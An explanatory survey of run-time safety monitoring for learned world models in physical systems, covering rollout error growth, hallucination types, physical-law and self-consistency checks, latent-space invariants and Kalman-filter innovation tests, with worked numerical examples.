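# Run-time safety monitoring of learned world models in aerospace, medical and industrial systems

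## Learned world models in physical systems and how they fail

Run-time safety monitoring of a learned world model means checking, while a machine is working, whether the neural network that predicts the machine's behaviour is still accurate enough to act on. A world model takes in a system's recent history and a proposed action, and predicts the system's next states or observations. A drone's controller can use one to predict where a burst of thrust will carry the aircraft, and an insulin pump's controller can use one to estimate blood glucose an hour after a dose. Engineers have long built such predictors from equations of physics or physiology, whose assumptions other engineers can read and dispute. A learned model instead gets its behaviour from data. In conditions outside that data, it still returns a prediction in the same format, often just as plausible, with nothing in the prediction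 itself to show that it is wrong.

The term "world model" is used broadly in everyday speech. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". In the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun defines it more narrowly as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition, based on function. Under that definition, the predicted state may consist of pixels, learned features or physical variables, and the model need not generate images of the future.

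### One step of prediction

Most world models that work from camera images have three parts. An encoder compresses the history of observations up to time t into a latent state zₜ, an internal vector that represents the current situation. A dynamics network takes zₜ and a proposed action aₜ and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, zₜ₊₁. A decoder then turns that prediction back into an image, or a smaller "task head" outputs only the quantity the controller needs, such as the chance of a collision.

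In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model of this kind with 350 million parameters. Its encoder reduces a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels from about 150,000 values to 4,096. The dynamics network works only on those 4,096 values, so later stages cannot recover information that the encoder drops or distorts.

Many physical systems can be modeled from sensor measurements without a camera. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang et al., 2026) builds a world model of a four-rotor drone from measured states (position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate) and the forces of the four motors. Two encoders compress the last half-second of states and actions, and a small recurrent network predicts the next latent state. Latent values have no physical units, so another network converts them into corrections to the drone's acceleration, and standard equations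 of motion turn the corrected acceleration into a predicted path. The latent dynamics model has about 9,000 parameters and runs on the drone's onboard computer. A model of blood glucose would work the same way, using sensor readings, insulin doses and meals, and a model of a chemical plant would use temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions.

Models that predict measured variables are much easier to monitor than image models. A measured variable has a unit, a plausible range and usually a sensor that measures the true value a moment later. An image model's latent state has none of these, and comparing the whole predicted image with the real one can give a low error just because the background has not moved.

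### What the predictions are for

Rao and colleagues use their model for planning. The controller generates 512 candidate action sequences, and the model predicts the drone's path under each one over the next second or less. The controller scores each predicted path against the desired path and combines the candidates into one sequence, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. It executes only the first action of that sequence, then repeats the process with new measurements.

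A developer can also train a controller on experience simulated by the model, then deploy the controller without the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, points out that such a controller can retain the model's biases. A monitor that checks the model's predictions cannot work in this case unless engineers keep the model running alongside the controller.

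The remaining uses are protective. A safety filter can consider predicted consequences when it accepts, modifies or rejects an action proposed by another controller. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement for vehicles and walking robots. A world model can also help to detect faults. If the model predicts a rise in flow after a valve opens and the flow meter shows none, the valve may be stuck. The difference between the predicted and measured values is called a residual. A large residual alone does not show whether the machine has broken or the model is wrong, and this ambiguity affects almost every monitoring method.

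### Why errors grow over a rollout

A planner needs predictions several steps ahead, so it feeds each prediction back into the model as the input for the next. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. Small errors become large ones in a rollout because, after the first step, the model is predicting from a state slightly different from the real one. Its second prediction therefore contains a new error plus the first error as altered by the dynamics.

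The error in a multi-step prediction can be bounded using the model's one-step error. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two nearby states. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε. Starting from zero error, applying this H times gives a bound of ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon H. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also notes this exponential growth. For a one-step error of 1 millimetre and a rollout of 20 steps, the bound is about 57 millimetres when L = 1.1 and 20 millimetres when L = 1. When L = 0.9, the bound stays below 10 millimetres however long the rollout runs.

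These are worst cases, but experiments show the same dependence on the system. Lambert and Pister's *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) varied the system, the data and the training, and found that the system's dynamics most affected the size and shape of the long-horizon error. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested models in simple simulated environments. One model, MoSim, had relatively low short-term error, but its error then grew exponentially. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence of accuracy twenty steps out.

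Ensembles of models, probabilistic predictions and shorter rollouts can reduce drift. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these remedies and concludes that none eliminates it. Rao and colleagues argue that predicting latent states avoids much of the drift that comes from feeding back full physical states, although their predictor still runs on its own output. Their drone flew outdoors on a model trained only in simulation. The planner also limits drift by discarding the old rollout and starting again from new measurements.

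A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can look best because the model is wrong about it. The more extensively the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such an error. In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. They call an error "decision critical" when it changes something the safety of the choice depends on, such as which plans count as feasible or which action ranks highest. Many prediction errors have no such effect, and raising an alarm for each of them would be a nuisance.

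### Three types of hallucination

Compounding describes how errors grow, but errors also differ in kind. The worst kind for a monitor is a hallucination, a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the real system would do. Hansen and Wang distinguish three types of hallucination by which part of the model fails.

- **Perceptual hallucination** happens in the encoder and decoder, before any prediction of the future. Given a maze that was absent from its training data, the model may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze that it was trained on. Every later step then runs in the wrong maze.
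- **Action-ignoring hallucination** (Hansen and Wang call it "action-marginalized") happens in the dynamics network. The predicted future looks reasonable but hardly depends on the action. To expose it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among test cases and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than a tenth, they count the actions as ignored. A planner gains nothing from such a model, since every candidate leads to much the same forecast.
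- **Scene-diverging hallucination** appears over several steps, when the rollout contains an event that the system's rules do not allow. In the video game Pong, the model may show the ball jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang trace all three to thin coverage in the training data. Their evidence is strongest for the perceptual type. On ten tasks absent from the training data, the quality of the model's reconstructed images was about 17 decibels on a standard scale, against 38 on familiar tasks. Retraining on fifty recorded runs of each new task, chosen using the model's own warning signals, raised the figure to 36. Retraining on runs in which the agent took no action improved the images almost as much, to nearly 35 decibels, but planning with that model scored 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier version with no training on those tasks had scored 0.28, even though its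 images of them were very poor. Better image reconstruction can therefore come with worse control. These results come from simulated tasks, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether they carry over to real robots with noisy sensors.

Thin coverage is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge or data and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric, or random, uncertainty comes from the system itself, such as wind gusts or noise in a glucose sensor. A monitor has to treat the two differently, because wide random variation may be normal and harmless if the controller allows for it, whereas high epistemic uncertainty means that the model has little knowledge or data to support its forecast. Ma and colleagues warn that, for any method of estimating either kind of uncertainty, better calibration of the model's probabilities will not recover a hazard that the latent state cannot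 represent, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van.

### The arm and the object

Real robots are a harder test of world models than simulators. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 335 episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave seven world models the first image and exact sequence of actions from each episode, then compared each predicted video with the real recording. In the longer episodes, which last about two minutes, roughly 40 per cent of attempts fail, so a model cannot do well by always predicting success.

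The models predict the robot's motion far better than the motion of the object it handles. In one comparison, positions were scored from 0 to 100 for how closely they matched the real recording. Over the first 30 seconds on one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The same gap appeared for every model on every robot, probably because the action sequence nearly determines the arm's path, while the object's path depends on contact, grip and friction. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument from driving benchmarks, that long rollouts preserve the appearance of motion but not the forces and constraints behind it, a distinction the term "compounding error" obscures.

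In the clearest example, the gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and misses it, but the model's predicted images show the gripper holding the fruit. The rollout receives no new images, so later predictions start from a grasp that never happened. The models had been trained on failures, since about a fifth of the attempts in that robot's training data were failed or clumsy. Duan and colleagues do not give a rate for this particular mistake, but they do report how often stated physical facts, such as which fruit is in which basket, held in the predicted images at the end of each attempt. The facts held on average 33 per cent of the time for Cosmos 3 over full episodes, and 60 per cent for GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on that robot.

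As expected, scores fell over longer predictions. Cosmos 3's overall score dropped from 54 in the first 30 seconds to 27 over the whole episode, and GE-Sim 2.0's dropped from 74 to 63. Predicting for two minutes without a new observation is much harder than predicting for a drone that replans from new measurements many times a second, so these scores are weak evidence about short-horizon control. The missed grasp matters more for safety because the whole error occurs within a single attempt and the picture looks fine.

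### The parts of a monitor

A runtime monitor has three parts: a signal, a threshold and a response. The signal is a number computed during operation, such as the difference between predicted and measured altitude. The threshold is the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. The response is what the machine does next, which may be to slow down, call a person or hand over to a simpler controller.

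A higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms (alarms when nothing is wrong) but more misses (no alarm when something is). Monitors check so often that even a low false-alarm rate per check can cause frequent interruptions. A monitor that checks 20 times a second and gives a false alarm on one check in a thousand will interrupt the machine every 50 seconds on average. Waiting for several high readings in a row reduces false alarms but lengthens the time to alert, which is the delay between the start of the fault and the alarm. That delay plus the time needed to respond must fit within the time left before harm, which may be a fraction of a second for a drone near a wall and many minutes for a patient whose glucose is drifting down.

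The signal comes from three kinds of check. A physical check tests whether a prediction obeys the laws and limits of the real system, such as conservation of mass or the top speed of a motor. A confidence check uses the model's recent errors or its internal uncertainty to estimate how far off the prediction is likely to be, and ties that estimate to a stated error rate. An envelope check tests whether the machine is still inside its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system has been shown to work acceptably.

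## Checking predictions against physical laws and limits

Physical checks rely on what engineers already know about the machine. They need no record of the model's past errors, and an engineer who has never worked with the model can read the rules and dispute them. But the checks miss wrong predictions that break none of the rules.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest rules limit a variable's value and how fast it can change. If x̂ₜ is the predicted value at step t and Δt is the time between steps, the rules are a ≤ x̂ₜ ≤ b and |x̂ₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ| ≤ r·Δt. The limits a and b come from the equipment (the liquid in a tank cannot fall below the floor or rise above the rim). The maximum rate r comes from the size of the pump, motor or valve that drives the change.

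A tank with a floor area of 2 m² and a net inflow of at most 6 litres per second can gain at most 360 litres, or 0.36 m³, in 60 seconds, which raises the level by 0.18 m. If a world model predicts a rise of 0.30 m in that time, the monitor can reject the prediction as impossible without waiting for the level sensor. But if the valves let in only 2 litres per second net, the level will rise by 0.06 m, and a prediction of 0.10 m will pass the check because it is below the 0.18 m limit, even though it is too high by two thirds.

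Every correct prediction satisfies a correctly set constraint, but so do many incorrect predictions. An alarm therefore means that either the prediction or the constraint is wrong, while the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

If every step of a rollout passes the rate limit, applying the same limit to longer stretches finds no further violations, because if no single step changes the value by more than r·Δt, k steps cannot change it by more than k·r·Δt. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) proves a version of this for a robot monitor that had computed both the single-step and multi-step checks.

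### Kinematic feasibility

A predicted path can be impossible to drive even when every variable is in range. A kinematic check uses position, velocity and acceleration together, but not masses or forces. For a car, it computes the acceleration, (v̂ₜ₊₁ − v̂ₜ)/Δt, and the curvature, which is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled. The acceleration must stay within what the tyres and engine allow, and the curvature must not exceed 1/R, where R is the radius of the tightest turn the car can make. The check needs these limits and an accurate time step.

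Learned models often break such limits. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) checked the output of HPTR, a neural network that predicts the paths of road users, against limits on acceleration and curvature. About 15.6 per cent of the predicted steps broke a limit, and 89.1 per cent of the predicted paths contained at least one such step. HPTR had learned to reproduce tracking errors in the driving dataset, whose recorded paths also break the limits. *TPK* (2025) found recorded vehicle accelerations of up to 202 m/s², about twenty times gravity, which can only come from such errors.

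Small position errors turn into large acceleration errors because the calculation divides by the time step twice. With ten samples a second, an error of 5 cm in one position changes the computed acceleration by up to 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can reach when braking. A monitor that raised an alarm at every infeasible step would interrupt the vehicle constantly, often over errors of a few centimetres. Engineers can smooth the path first or require several violations in a row before the monitor raises an alarm.

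### Conservation of mass and energy

The tank's rate limit has to allow for the largest possible inflow. A conservation law uses the actual flows, so it is much tighter. The volume of water in the tank changes only by what flows in and out, which gives the residual

r = (ĥₜ₊₁ − ĥₜ) − (Δt/A)(Q_in − Q_out),

where ĥ is the predicted level, A is the floor area and Q_in and Q_out are the flows. The monitor raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a tolerance. For the prediction of 0.10 m that passed the rate limit, the residual is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 m, and a tolerance of 0.01 m catches it. The check needs the flows over the predicted interval, so the monitor must either work them out from the planned valve and pump settings or wait for the meters. A leak still defeats it. If 2 litres per second escape through a crack that no meter covers, the level stays put, and a predicted rise of 0.06 m satisfies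 the equation perfectly.

Water-treatment engineers already use this rule to detect attacks on sensors. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) calculates the expected water level in a real plant's tank from its valve and pump commands. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a similar rule for the tanks of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, with a tolerance found by experiment. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) fits the coefficients to recorded SWaT data instead of taking them from drawings. The fitted values approximate ±Δt/A, and a constant offset absorbs unmetered losses and sensor bias. In one recorded attack, the level reading fell by 1 mm per second while the metered flows were filling the tank, which violated the balance. The sensor readings were false in that case, but a world model that predicted the same levels would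 produce the same residual. Choosing a tolerance with a known false-alarm rate requires calibration.

Similarly, a machine's mechanical energy E cannot rise by more than the work W that its motors and surroundings supply, so predicted states should satisfy E(x̂ₜ₊₁) − E(x̂ₜ) ≤ W. The check requires masses, speeds, heights and an estimate of W. It is useful even for accurate models, because *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) shows that a network can closely approximate an object's motion while violating conservation of energy. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) describes rollouts that gain energy when the real system is losing it.

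Conservation laws hold only under certain conditions, and a monitor that ignores those conditions can mistake a normal change for a prediction error. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) trained a network to predict a ball bouncing inside a box and tested which signals picked out its worst predictions. Each signal was scored by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad prediction gets a higher value than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The change in the ball's energy had an average AUC of 0.80 over six prediction lengths, even though the ball loses some energy at each bounce. The change in its momentum had an average AUC of 0.50. Momentum is conserved for the ball and the walls together, but each bounce reverses part of the ball's own momentum, so the signal mostly reflected the number of bounces.

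### Direction of effect

Even when engineers have no equation for an effect, they may know its direction, and a monitor can check the model's predictions against that. For example, opening the inlet valve further cannot lower a tank's level, and adding payload cannot make a drone climb faster at the same thrust. The monitor runs the model twice from the same state, changing one input, and compares the two predictions. If increasing the input should never lower the outcome, then ŷ(s, u′) ≥ ŷ(s, u) whenever u′ > u, where ŷ is the predicted outcome from state s under input u. For an effect in the opposite direction, such as that of insulin on glucose, the inequality reverses.

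A model whose predictions hardly depend on the action passes this test, because a difference of zero satisfies the inequality. Requiring a minimum difference, ŷ(s, u′) − ŷ(s, u) ≥ c with c above zero, would expose the hallucinations that Hansen and Wang describe, in which the model ignores the action. But choosing c requires more knowledge than choosing the sign of an effect, and many effects hold only within a range. For example, pressing the accelerator harder speeds up a car only until the wheels spin.

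### Comparing a model with itself

Some world models can predict any number of steps ahead in a single pass. Such a model should give the same answer by two routes: a direct two-step forecast should equal two one-step forecasts in a row. If φₙ is the n-step forecast from state z under a sequence of actions a, the disagreement is

Δ = ‖φₕ₊ₖ(z, a₁…aₕ₊ₖ) − φₖ(φₕ(z, a₁…aₕ), aₕ₊₁…aₕ₊ₖ)‖.

The direct forecast and the step-by-step forecast must use the same actions, and the state must include everything that affects the future. Mathematicians call the version without actions the semigroup property. The check needs no physical knowledge or measurements, but the model must accept several horizons. A model that predicts only one step at a time has no direct two-step forecast to compare. Or gives the formula with actions but could not test it, because the predictor accepted only sequences of exactly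 32 commands.

Suppose the model's error is at most ε at both horizons, and the real dynamics amplify small differences by at most a factor L over the second step. The direct forecast is then off by at most ε. In the two-step forecast, the dynamics amplify the first step's error to at most Lε, and the second step adds at most another ε. The two forecasts can therefore differ by at most ε(2 + L), as Lakshmanan and Chopra show. A larger difference proves that the model's error exceeds ε somewhere, but a smaller one doesn't rule this out, because both forecasts can be wrong in the same way.

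Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, measured the disagreement, divided by the size of the direct forecast, in networks that simulate heat flow and a simple fluid equation. Across all models and test cases, this relative disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.635 with rollout error. Within a single model and system, under familiar conditions, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.59. Part of the pooled correlation probably comes from differences between models, which don't help a run-time monitor that checks only one model.

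Lakshmanan and Chopra obtained better results by comparing a full-length forecast with two half-length ones. They tested a chemical reaction, a supersonic gas and the bouncing ball under familiar and altered conditions. The comparison did better than chance in 53 of 54 combinations, with a median AUC of 0.76. The exception, at 0.44, was the ball under strongly altered gravity and bounciness, where the model miscounted bounces over the whole flight in both the full-length and half-length forecasts. For the ball under familiar conditions, they report an average of 0.86, against 0.80 for the energy check. That lead is uncertain, because their results from a single training run on the same test average about 0.79.

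They also trained networks only to minimise this disagreement. The disagreement fell by about six orders of magnitude while the prediction error stayed flat. The networks had learned to return their input unchanged, which made their predictions consistent with each other but no more accurate.

### Smooth motion and the forces behind it

When engineers lack hard limits, they can derive limits from recorded motion and flag any motion unlike the recordings. A study by Or compared this approach with a check that relates the motion to the commands. The data came from PushT, a task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block across a table, and included only the pusher's position and the positions it was commanded to reach. The study used 700 unaltered windows of 3.2 seconds and 5,250 altered ones, made with six kinds of edit at five strengths. Some edits displaced, delayed or rotated part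 of the path, and others reordered or shifted the commands.

The motion-shape score measured unusually large differences between successive positions, and between those differences. Its AUC was 0.592, little better than guessing. The other score, a transition residual, used five small networks to predict each next position from the current position and command, then took the largest gap between their average prediction and the position in the window. Its AUC was 0.982. Taking the maximum of three scores, for position changes, command changes and a scaled version of the residual, gave an AUC of 0.957, so adding the weaker checks made the ranking slightly worse.

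The test favours the transition residual. Every edit changed only the positions or only the commands, which creates the mismatch that the residual measures. Two of the six edits changed only the commands, which the motion-shape score does not use. A world model's own errors may not create this mismatch, since a hallucinated path can agree with the commands and still be wrong about the block. The labels also record only whether Or edited a window, and an edited window may still be physically possible. The 98 per cent detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a transition residual would work in service, though Or's result is good evidence that smooth-looking motion is a poor test by itself.

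*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* examines the same gap between motion and its causes with a measure called the imagined kinematic-consistency error, or iKCE. It compares each predicted state with a simple extrapolation of the one before:

iKCE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖².

Here T is the number of steps and kin is a formula such as "keep moving at the same velocity", which needs only positions, velocities and the time step. A model that only extended the current velocity would score exactly zero, although real bodies depart from that line whenever a force acts on them. A low score therefore does not show that a model represents forces, and a high score can come from real forces or from error.

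For this reason, the study examined how the score changes with physical conditions. It trained DreamerV3, a widely used world model, on a simulated two-legged walker. The model's rollouts scored about 180 times as high as the real simulation over 16 steps, and about 30 times as high over 64 steps. The researchers then varied the ground friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. At 0.2 times normal friction, the trained walker earned less than half its normal reward. Over 64 steps, the real simulation's score rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.220 on logarithmic scales, so a tenfold drop in friction went with a score about 1.7 times as high. The model's slope was −0.009, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its imagined walker moved in much the same way on slippery and rough ground. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* describes a similar failure,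 in which a model given a changed law still predicts according to the law in its training data.

DreamerV3 had trained only on normal friction, which might explain its near-zero slope, so the researchers trained another copy across the full range. Its slope was also close to zero (−0.026). But under that copy's controller, the real simulation's slope shrank to −0.114, and the difference between the two slopes was no longer statistically clear. Each rollout also started from only five observations, or an eighth of a second, which is less than one stride and may be too short to reveal how slippery the ground is. The friction sweep is more useful as a test before deployment than as an alarm, because a working robot cannot vary the friction of the floor.

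### Checking for one consistent object

A monitor can also work backwards from the predicted motion to the properties of the object. Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *IMPLY*, do this for a puck that strikes a box at speed v and makes it slide a distance d. The distance depends on the box's mass m and friction μ, and a simulator supplies the relationship log d = f(v, m, μ). Given predicted slides d̂ₖ at several speeds vₖ, the method finds the mass and friction that minimise

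Σₖ (f(vₖ, m, μ) − log d̂ₖ)².

The root-mean-square remainder after the fit, called disagreement, is near zero if one box fits all the predictions and large if each prediction implies a different box.

On its own, this test has the same weakness as other self-consistency tests. Mehta and Baviskar built a stand-in model that predicted the typical slide for each speed, whatever box was on the table. A single typical box fit its predictions almost perfectly, with a disagreement of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for a simulator with the true properties. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.70. They then added two observed pushes of the actual box to the sum, so the fitted object also had to match real motion. The stand-in's disagreement rose to 0.165 and the AUC to 1.00.

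They repeated the test with V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model trained on video, after adapting it to the scene. When its input included two earlier pushes of the same box, its predicted slides had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones across 300 new boxes. With pushes of a different box, the correlation was 0.05. Disagreement among the predictions alone was lower with pushes of the same box for 52 per cent of boxes, no better than chance. The version anchored to observed motion was right for 73 per cent, and its correlations with the size of the error were 0.92 or higher.

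The anchor matters most because it adds information from outside the model. It also limits the method to individual objects the robot has already pushed and types of contact for which someone has supplied a simulator. In these tests, the same simulation environment provided both the true slides and the rule for judging them, but a robot in a warehouse would have to use a less accurate rule.

### Building constraints into the model

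Developers can also design or train the model to follow the rule instead of checking its output. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* distinguishes several ways to do this. A penalty during training makes violations less likely but does not prevent them, while an architecture can make it impossible to violate a particular law. A hybrid model computes the known physics from equations and learns only the rest, such as friction or drag, much like the drone model of Rao and colleagues.

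In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) force a network's predictions to stay close to a trusted reference model M. For a car, M is a standard set of steering equations. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, sample M in each cell, and record its lowest and highest outputs, Lo and Up. The prediction is then Lo + σ(f)·(Up − Lo), where σ maps the network's raw output f to a value between 0 and 1. Because M is continuous, it takes every value between Lo and Up somewhere in the cell. The prediction therefore differs from M by at most the width of the cell times the steepest slope of M.

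This guarantees that predictions stay close to M, but not that they stay close to the real system. If the unconstrained network is always within ε of the truth, and the real system stays close to M, then clipping the network's output to the interval gives an error below 2ε + α·s. Here s is the size of the largest cell and α is a constant. The worst-case error can double even with very small cells. If M leaves out something important, such as a worn brake, the constraint can move a correct prediction towards a wrong value.

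Sridhar and colleagues tested the constraint on simulated cars, drones and insulin pumps and found that it reduced accuracy only slightly. For the car, the average departure from M fell by about four orders of magnitude, and the prediction error was similar or slightly higher. An ordinary network predicted that a parked car with no throttle would drift away over 20 steps, while the constrained network predicted that it would stay nearly still. For the insulin model, the worst violation of the rule that more insulin lowers glucose shrank by a factor of about 20. Some violation remained because two predictions can both stay close to M and still be in the wrong order.

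Built-in constraints can also hide errors from a monitor. Suppose a developer clips the tank model's predicted rise at 0.18 m. The impossible forecast of 0.30 m then becomes 0.18 m, which is possible but may be just as useless to the controller, and the rate check never raises an alarm. A designer who clips predictions should run the check on the raw output before clipping it.

### Checks in latent space

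All these rules apply to quantities with units, so they can't be applied directly to latent values, which have none. Mehta and Baviskar therefore fitted a linear formula that estimates the slide distance from V-JEPA 2-AC's internal features. The formula is another learned component, and its errors look like violations by the world model.

Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, argues that a monitor should always convert the latent state back to physical variables before applying the known law. A latent quantity that stays constant is not a reliable substitute for energy, because the true energy of the predicted motion can still drift. Wang bounds the energy error after n steps by e₀ + e_d + n·δ, where e₀ is the error from encoding the first observation, e_d is the error from decoding, and δ is the largest energy drift per step. If the tolerance is 1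 joule, e₀ is 0.2, e_d is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, the bound guarantees that the error stays within tolerance for ten steps, but it would guarantee none if e₀ and e_d alone added up to 1 joule.

Wang's experiments show how quickly this guarantee shrinks. For two orbiting bodies described by their true positions and momenta, an architecture that builds in the geometry of frictionless mechanics gave a usable guarantee in all five training runs, but it covered only one to six steps, and an unconstrained model gave none. When the models had to learn their own coordinates, the orbit problem yielded no guarantee, and on a pendulum the special architecture lost its advantage over an unconstrained network. With images of a pendulum, a model trained to keep a learned quantity constant did better and gave a usable guarantee in nine runs out of ten, after Wang excluded cases in which decoding was unstable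 (up to 2.3 per cent).

Learned quantities may still be useful as warning signals. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained DreamerV3 on video of a frictionless pendulum and searched its latent state for a quantity that stayed constant within each recording but differed between recordings. In three trained models, this quantity correlated at about 0.97 with the pendulum's real energy. It stayed nearly constant while the model received real images and drifted once the model ran on its own predictions. Resetting it to its starting value at each step cut the image error over 50 steps by about 3 per cent, although some randomly chosen constraints worked better on one of the three models.

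The same search on untrained networks found quantities whose correlation with energy was as high as 0.91, so a high correlation does not show that a model has learned any physics. An engineer who finds an "energy" reading in a model's latent state should run the same search on an untrained copy before relying on that reading. Bao's pendulum also had no motor, friction or contact with anything, so it is unclear whether the latent state of a model of a working machine contains a comparable quantity to monitor.

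## Prediction error and internal uncertainty as warning signals

A physical check can reject a prediction only if the prediction breaks a known rule. To catch other errors, a monitor can compare the prediction with the next measurement, which provides real evidence but only after the machine has acted. The monitor can also use the model itself to estimate how uncertain the prediction is. This estimate is available before the machine acts, but it comes from the same model that may be wrong.

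### The innovation test

The standard comparison comes from the Kalman filter, a method that engineers have used since the 1960s to track aircraft and spacecraft. The filter predicts the next state with a linear model, then corrects the prediction when measurements arrive. It also keeps a covariance matrix P, which describes how far off the predicted state is likely to be. The innovation ν is the difference between the measured and predicted sensor readings:

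ν = y − Cx̂.

Here y holds the readings, x̂ is the predicted state, and C converts a state into the readings it should produce. If the model and its noise estimates are correct, the innovation averages zero and has covariance

S = CPCᵀ + R,

where R is the covariance of the sensor noise. An error of 2 m is alarming if the typical error is 0.5 m and ordinary if it is 3 m, so the test scales the innovation by S:

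d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

With one sensor, d² is the squared number of standard deviations between prediction and measurement. With several sensors, multiplying ν by S^(−1/2) gives independent values with variance 1, and d² is the sum of their squares. If the errors are Gaussian, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that this calculation needs only the sensor readings, whereas the equivalent test on the state estimate needs the true state. For two sensors, the chance that d² exceeds a value x is e^(−x/2). Setting this chance to 0.01 gives a threshold of −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21.

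Suppose a drone has two altimeters, each with a noise variance of 0.1 m², and the predicted altitude has a variance of 0.9 m². The two innovations then each have a variance of 1 m² and a covariance of 0.9 m², because they share the predicted altitude. If both altimeters read 2 m above the prediction, d² is 4.2 and the monitor raises no alarm, since an ordinary error in the predicted altitude would explain both readings. If one reads 2 m above and the other 2 m below, d² is 80.

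The 4.2 is also an example of how a large P makes the test tolerant, since a filter with a very uncertain state estimate will accept almost any reading. For this reason, a monitor for robot teams in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) stops declaring new faults when the total variance in P exceeds a limit, and marks the data as uninformative instead.

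### From one test to an hour of tests

At 10 Hz the monitor makes 36,000 tests an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per test gives 360 false alarms an hour. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives the rule that the average number of tests between false alarms is one divided by the false-alarm rate per test. One false alarm an hour therefore requires a rate of 1 in 36,000, which raises the two-sensor threshold from 9.21 to 21.0.

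Engineers can also combine several tests. If false alarms are independent, three in a row have a chance of about one in a million, or one occurrence every 28 hours at 10 Hz, and waiting for the third delays the alarm by only 0.2 seconds. The robot-team monitor uses this approach, changing its label from healthy to suspect after a set number of consecutive triggers and to fault after a longer run. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the amount by which each d² exceeds an allowance and raises an alarm when the total gets too large, so it can catch a small, persistent error.

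The 28-hour figure depends on the residuals being independent over time, which holds for a Kalman filter with a correct model. Other residuals are usually correlated over time, and *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) notes that this makes the test difficult. A learned drone model that underestimates drag will be wrong in the same direction for as long as a headwind lasts, so three high readings in a row may be almost as common as one.

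A filter can also adapt to a fault. When a robot stalls, the filter corrects its estimated rate of progress to near zero and then predicts no movement, so the innovation becomes small again. This is probably why the robot-team monitor needs a separate rule that flags a robot as stalled when its estimated rate of progress stays near zero, even if d² is below the threshold.

Many tracking systems discard measurements that fail the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the remaining innovations no longer follow the original distribution. For two sensors, d² should average 2, but the remaining values average 1.91 if the system discards everything above 9.21, and 1.68 if it uses the 95 per cent threshold of 5.99. An engineer who checks only the remaining readings may wrongly conclude that the filter overestimates its own errors.

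### Latent prediction error

Learned world models rarely come with a trustworthy S. For a latent state of 4,096 values, S would have more than 8 million distinct entries, and the errors need not be Gaussian. Monitors therefore often use a plain distance. The encoder turns the new observation into a latent state zₜ₊₁, and the monitor compares it with the predicted one:

e = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖.

The chi-square distribution no longer supplies a threshold, so developers set one from errors recorded in normal operation, often with conformal prediction.

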